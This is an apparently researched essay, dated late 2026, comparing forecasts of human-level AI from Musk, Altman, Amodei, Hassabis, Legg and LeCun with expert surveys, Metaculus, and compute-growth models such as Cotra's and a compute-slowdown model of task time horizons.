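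The Hendrycks scores come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by four researchers at RAND, a policy research organization. The review also separates three events that forecasters often mix up: the first time such an AI exists in a laboratory, its wide use, and a measurable change in the economy. American factories got their productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they began to adopt it. So a computer scientist who says 2030 and an economist who says 2045 could both be right if they mean different events.

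### Six people's dates

The table includes dates that have already expired. Where a speaker named a year, the remaining time runs to the end of it.

| Who | Said in | What AI will do | When | Remaining time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2017 | Outperform people at everything | 2030–2040 | 13–23 |
| Musk | Apr 2024 | Be smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | 1.7 |
| Musk | Jan 2026 | The same | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 0.9–1.9 |
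| Musk | Aug 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | 1.3 |
| Musk | Sep 2026 | "Beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | 1.3–2.3 |
| Amodei | Jan 2025 | Reach human level | 2027–28 | 2–3 |
| Anthropic | Mar 2025 | "Powerful AI systems" emerge | Late 2026 or early 2027 | about 2 |
| Amodei | Jan 2026 | Do Nobel-level research in several fields | 2027–28 | 1–2 |
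| Sam Altman, OpenAI | by Jan 2025 | Reach superintelligence | In "a few thousand days" | over 5 |
| Altman | Aug 2026 | Be what he would consider AGI | End of 2026 | 0.3 |
| Hassabis | Dec 2025 | Reach human level | 2030–2035 | 5–10 |
| Hassabis | Jun 2026 | The same | 2029–2031 | 3–5 |
| Hassabis | Oct 2026 | The same | Late 2028 to late 2029 | 2–3 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011 | Reach human level | 2028, on average | 17 |
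| Legg | Oct 2023 | The same, with a 50% chance | 2028 | 5 |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | Oct 2024 | Reach human level | "Several years if not a decade" | several to 10 or more |

Elon Musk has pushed back two of his AI forecasts. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" (Fortune, 2024). At Davos, about three weeks after that date passed, he forecast the same milestone for the end of 2026. He also predicted in April 2024 that AI would surpass all of humanity combined in five years, or about 2029. In January 2026 NDTV quoted him as saying "call it 5 years from now", or about 2031.

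In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compares Musk's statements from April 2024 and August 2026 and finds only that the date quietly moved from 2025 to 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of such forecasts, says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and got no reply. Marcus is a little unfair about the wording, because the newer claim covers only digital work and excludes anything that requires what Musk called "shaping atoms", which makes the milestone easier to reach even though its date is later.

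In 2017, Musk responded to a study that forecast human-level AI in 2060 by predicting it would arrive between 2030 and 2040, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. His range looks reasonable now. As with driverless cars, his longest-range forecasts were his best.

As a further reason, Musk said in a 2024 interview that AI hardware was growing tenfold a year, and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months. Tenfold annual growth would have multiplied it about 54 times between that interview and the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity, which was roughly tripling each year, would have grown about sevenfold over the same period. OpenAI is only one company, but its growth makes Musk's figure look much too high.

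Altman promised a system that he himself would consider AGI by December 31. Heath (2026) interviewed him for Time magazine in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, and the forecast appears in Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general y por qué Sam Altman asegura* (2026). The case that OpenAI has reached AGI by its own definition is weak, since in October its agents still could not finish most research tasks of four hours or more without help. But Altman also said that the ability to invent new things was especially close to what he means by AGI, and OpenAI's models have produced a great deal of new mathematics since then. He could sincerely declare success, and most outsiders could reasonably disagree.

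Sam Altman's statements about AGI are hard to fit into a consistent timeline. In January 2025 he was confident that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", according to Fortune (2025). By January 2026, Kahn reported, he had said that AI was already beginning to move past AGI toward superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all people combined. Seven months later he said AGI was still a few months away. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said then that the company was about 80% of the way there, which Infobae describes as an internal estimate not based on any scale.

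Between December 2025 and October 2026, the midpoint of Hassabis's forecast range for human-level AI moved about four years earlier, from mid-2033 to spring 2029, though he did not loosen his definition.

It is less clear why he changed his forecast. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* credits progress with autonomous agents, and the Chinese news outlet The Paper (2026) mentions work at his drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. In April he had called compute the biggest bottleneck, but neither article reports him saying that more compute changed his mind. He has also admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. Since August he has been Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chairman and no longer runs the laboratory day to day, so he has a little less reason to promote its products.

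Amodei's forecast has stayed the same, give or take some months. He said two to three years in January 2025 and one to two years in January 2026. Both mean January 2027 to January 2028, a period that starts next month. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has kept the same date for longer than anyone. He published it on his blog, repeated it to Dwarkesh Patel in 2023, and traced it to his expectation around 2001 that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially. His date is based on compute, but he set it before the AI boom, so the boom cannot have influenced it.

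LeCun has given too few dates to score. When he gave an estimate in 2024, he warned that the distribution "has a long tail". At Davos in 2026 he said that language models would never reach human level. By then he had left Meta to found a company that pursues a different method. If he is right, the other five are extrapolating from the wrong trend.

### Surveys and crowds

In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the team's 2022 survey, which came before ChatGPT's release.

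The team also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the forecast was 2116, compared with 2164 the year before. This is inconsistent with the forecast for tasks, because it is hard to see which jobs would stay out of reach for another 69 years once machines could do every task better than people. Respondents seem to have answered differently because one question made them think of tasks and the other of whole careers. Even when the definition stays the same, rewording the question can move the median by 10 to 15 years.

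The sample has weaknesses too. People who think AI has great potential are more likely to become AI researchers, and knowing how to build models doesn't necessarily help them predict when better ones will be built. Most importantly, the researchers answered before the first reasoning models came out and before coding agents were widely used, although the journal version of the paper appeared only in October 2025.

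*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people, and 170 replied. About two-thirds of the replies came from attendees of conferences the two had organized, who responded at much higher rates than the others invited. The median forecast was 2040 among attendees of a conference devoted to AGI and 2050 among the 100 most-cited researchers. The table compares this survey with others and with forecasts on Metaculus.

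| Who answered | Asked in | Even chance by | Remaining time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 people at an AI conference | 2011 | 2050 | 39 |
| Müller and Bostrom's 170 | 2012–13 | 2040 | 27 |
| Metaculus users | 2020 | about 2070 | 50 |
| Grace's respondents | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace's respondents | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Metaculus users | early 2026 | about 2033 | 7 |

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 older predictions and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. Experts did no better than amateurs, and the predictions looked much like earlier ones that had already failed. The RAND review calls this a moving horizon and notes that the data set was small. Grace's 2023 result drew attention for its 13-year drop, but at 24 years away it still fits this pattern. The Metaculus forecast departs from the pattern, since its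 remaining time fell by 43 years over a six-year period. However, Metaculus users are forecasting something easier, because the site needs criteria that a moderator can check.

In the oldest poll, from 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult. Only 1% said 10 years, 17% said 20, and 19% said 50, which would have been 2022. The 25% who said more than 50 years are the only ones who may still be right, so the field was not always too optimistic, even in its early decades.

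Survey forecasts have also been far too late for milestones that AI has already reached. In 2009, the median forecast among 21 people at an AGI conference was that AI would pass a third-grade exam in 2030, but models were passing much harder exams by 2023. In the 2025 expert panel, a quarter of respondents gave AI a 30% chance or less of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and AI solved one about a year later.

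Not all forecasts have moved earlier. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, released a new forecasting model that December. It put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had, mostly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. The group was known for short timelines and lengthened them after working through its own assumptions, which makes it harder to believe that forecasters are simply following prevailing opinion.

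### Turning compute into a date

Compute-based models try to do without opinion. They estimate how much computing a human-level system would need, and then how long developers will take to get there. The quantity they track is effective compute:

effective compute = spending × computing per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

The second factor rises as chips improve. The third rises when researchers find methods that get the same result from fewer operations. If a milestone needs N times as much effective compute as developers use now, and the total grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

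t = ln N / ln g.

Say the milestone needs 1,000 times more. If effective compute triples each year, the wait is 6.3 years, and if it doubles, 10 years.

Demand for AI affects these forecasts mainly through spending. For illustration, if chips gave 1.25 times as much computing per dollar each year and algorithms became 1.2 times as efficient, together they would contribute a factor of 1.5 a year.

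| Growth in spending per year | Growth in effective compute | Years to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 6.3 |
| 1.33 times | 2 times | 10 |
| None | 1.5 times | 17 |

If spending keeps doubling, the milestone therefore comes more than ten years earlier than it would with flat budgets. If spending instead doubled overnight and then returned to its usual growth, the milestone would come only about seven and a half months earlier, since ln 2 / ln 3 is 0.63 years. The date depends mainly on how many years in a row customers and investors will fund further increases.

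Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this kind in 2020. She based the computing requirement on estimates of how much computing the human brain does, and got a median of about 2050. Spending then grew and algorithms improved faster than she had assumed, and people who put the newer figures into such models get dates around 2030. The boom did shorten the forecast in this case, and readers can trace how, because the inputs changed while the model's structure stayed the same.

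Spending also indicates what companies expect. The largest technology companies put over $300 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, whereas Cyc, the most ambitious AI project of the 1980s boom, got about $500 million over a decade. Companies do not usually spend that much on something they think is unlikely to work. But the firms that spend the most also tend to forecast the earliest dates, and the spending and the forecasts support each other. A company may also invest because it fears a rival will build AGI first, even if it believes only that AGI is possible soon.

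### If the spending slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to time horizons. They start from two assumptions. A model's horizon, Y, depends on its training compute, C, multiplied by an efficiency factor, A, that stands for better algorithms. And A improves through experiments, which need compute of their own, E. In the long run that gives

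growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E).

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If C and E grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is a fixed multiple of that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

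In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress can't make up for a slowdown in compute growth, because it eventually slows along with the experiments it depends on. The simple calculation above instead assumed that algorithms would keep improving at 1.2 times a year even after budgets stopped growing.

They tested one piece of the argument on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not much in training method. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute. The linear fit explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how the larger models were trained, though the trend flattened somewhat at the top. Because they tested only two families, they don't consider the evidence decisive.

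They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2029 if the old trend continued, but not until 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay the one-month milestone by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because a smaller share of the growth they need happens before the slowdown. In the earlier example, if effective compute triples each year for three years and then doubles each year, a milestone that needs 1,000 times more arrives 1.9 years late, and one that needs 10,000 times more arrives 3.1 years late.

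The 2026 results do not fit this model well. METR now finds horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues had found OpenAI's research compute and its horizons growing at nearly the same rate, so their model implies that research compute should now also be growing about tenfold a year. OpenAI's total capacity is growing only about threefold a year. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks. OpenAI may have moved a larger share of its capacity into research, or AI agents may now be contributing research labor, which Whitfill and colleagues left out of their main model. They acknowledge that this omission rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself without extra chips, and that the model holds only until one begins.

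The dates need revising either way. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from the 27 hours that METR measured in November 2026. A public model would reach that horizon around the autumn of 2027 at the current pace, or around the middle of 2028 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. The 2033 date would be right only if horizons doubled about once every two and a half years from now on. A slowdown after 2028 is quite plausible, given how much OpenAI expects its own growth to fall. It would come too late to delay this milestone much, but it could add years to milestones that need far more compute, possibly including human-level AI.

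### Objections and replies

Nobody knows how much compute human-level AI would require. Estimates of the brain's computing vary by orders of magnitude depending on what one measures, and the brain may be the wrong guide, since nobody has shown that matching its computing would produce its abilities. Defenders of compute-based forecasting models can answer that fast growth in compute limits how far such errors move the forecast date. If effective compute triples each year, an error of a factor of ten moves the date by 2.1 years, and an error of a factor of 100,000 moves it by 10.5. If effective compute only doubles each year, the larger error moves it by nearly 17 years. This argument holds only while compute keeps growing quickly, and it fails completely if no amount of compute is enough for current methods.

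Training data may run out first. One estimate is that developers will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. There is little sign so far that a shortage is slowing progress, since OpenAI's pretraining results improved much faster in 2026 than in the years before. Models can also learn from text written by other models, though it isn't known how much this will help.

LeCun's objection is more basic. He argues that language models do well because "language is easy", and that without a model of the physical world they cannot predict the consequences of their actions, which is why there are no household robots and no cars that drive themselves everywhere. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are good evidence that these systems can do more than repeat what they have read, but they do little to answer LeCun, because proving a theorem doesn't require knowing how a glass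 falls off a table.

Hassabis stands between the two sides. In January 2026 he thought that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs", and listed gaps such as continuous learning, long-term memory and planning. He named much the same gaps in April. He has since cut his estimate by several years, though reports of his October interview do not mention that anyone had closed those gaps. Perhaps he expects AI to help find the missing ideas. The RAND researchers describe a pessimistic view on this point, that current systems may be unable to invent the designs that would replace them. Epoch AI's October experiment, in which models failed to match a recent human training method, mildly supports this view.

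Others doubt that there is a single threshold to forecast. AI already exceeds every mathematician at some tasks and still makes elementary mistakes at others. It may go on like that, so that by the time it has closed the last gap it will have been superhuman at nearly everything else for years, and no date in between will stand out. Definitions are also slippery in practice. The RAND review at one point attaches the 2012 survey's wording, about most professions, to Grace's 2023 results, which concerned every task. (Language models wrote most of the draft, and the four researchers checked and revised it.)

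The RAND researchers suggest watching for events that anyone would recognize instead of arguing about the year human-level AI will arrive. They propose that planners stop assuming a long wait if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Neither has happened. METR's longest measured horizon is a little over three working days, and Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development in August.
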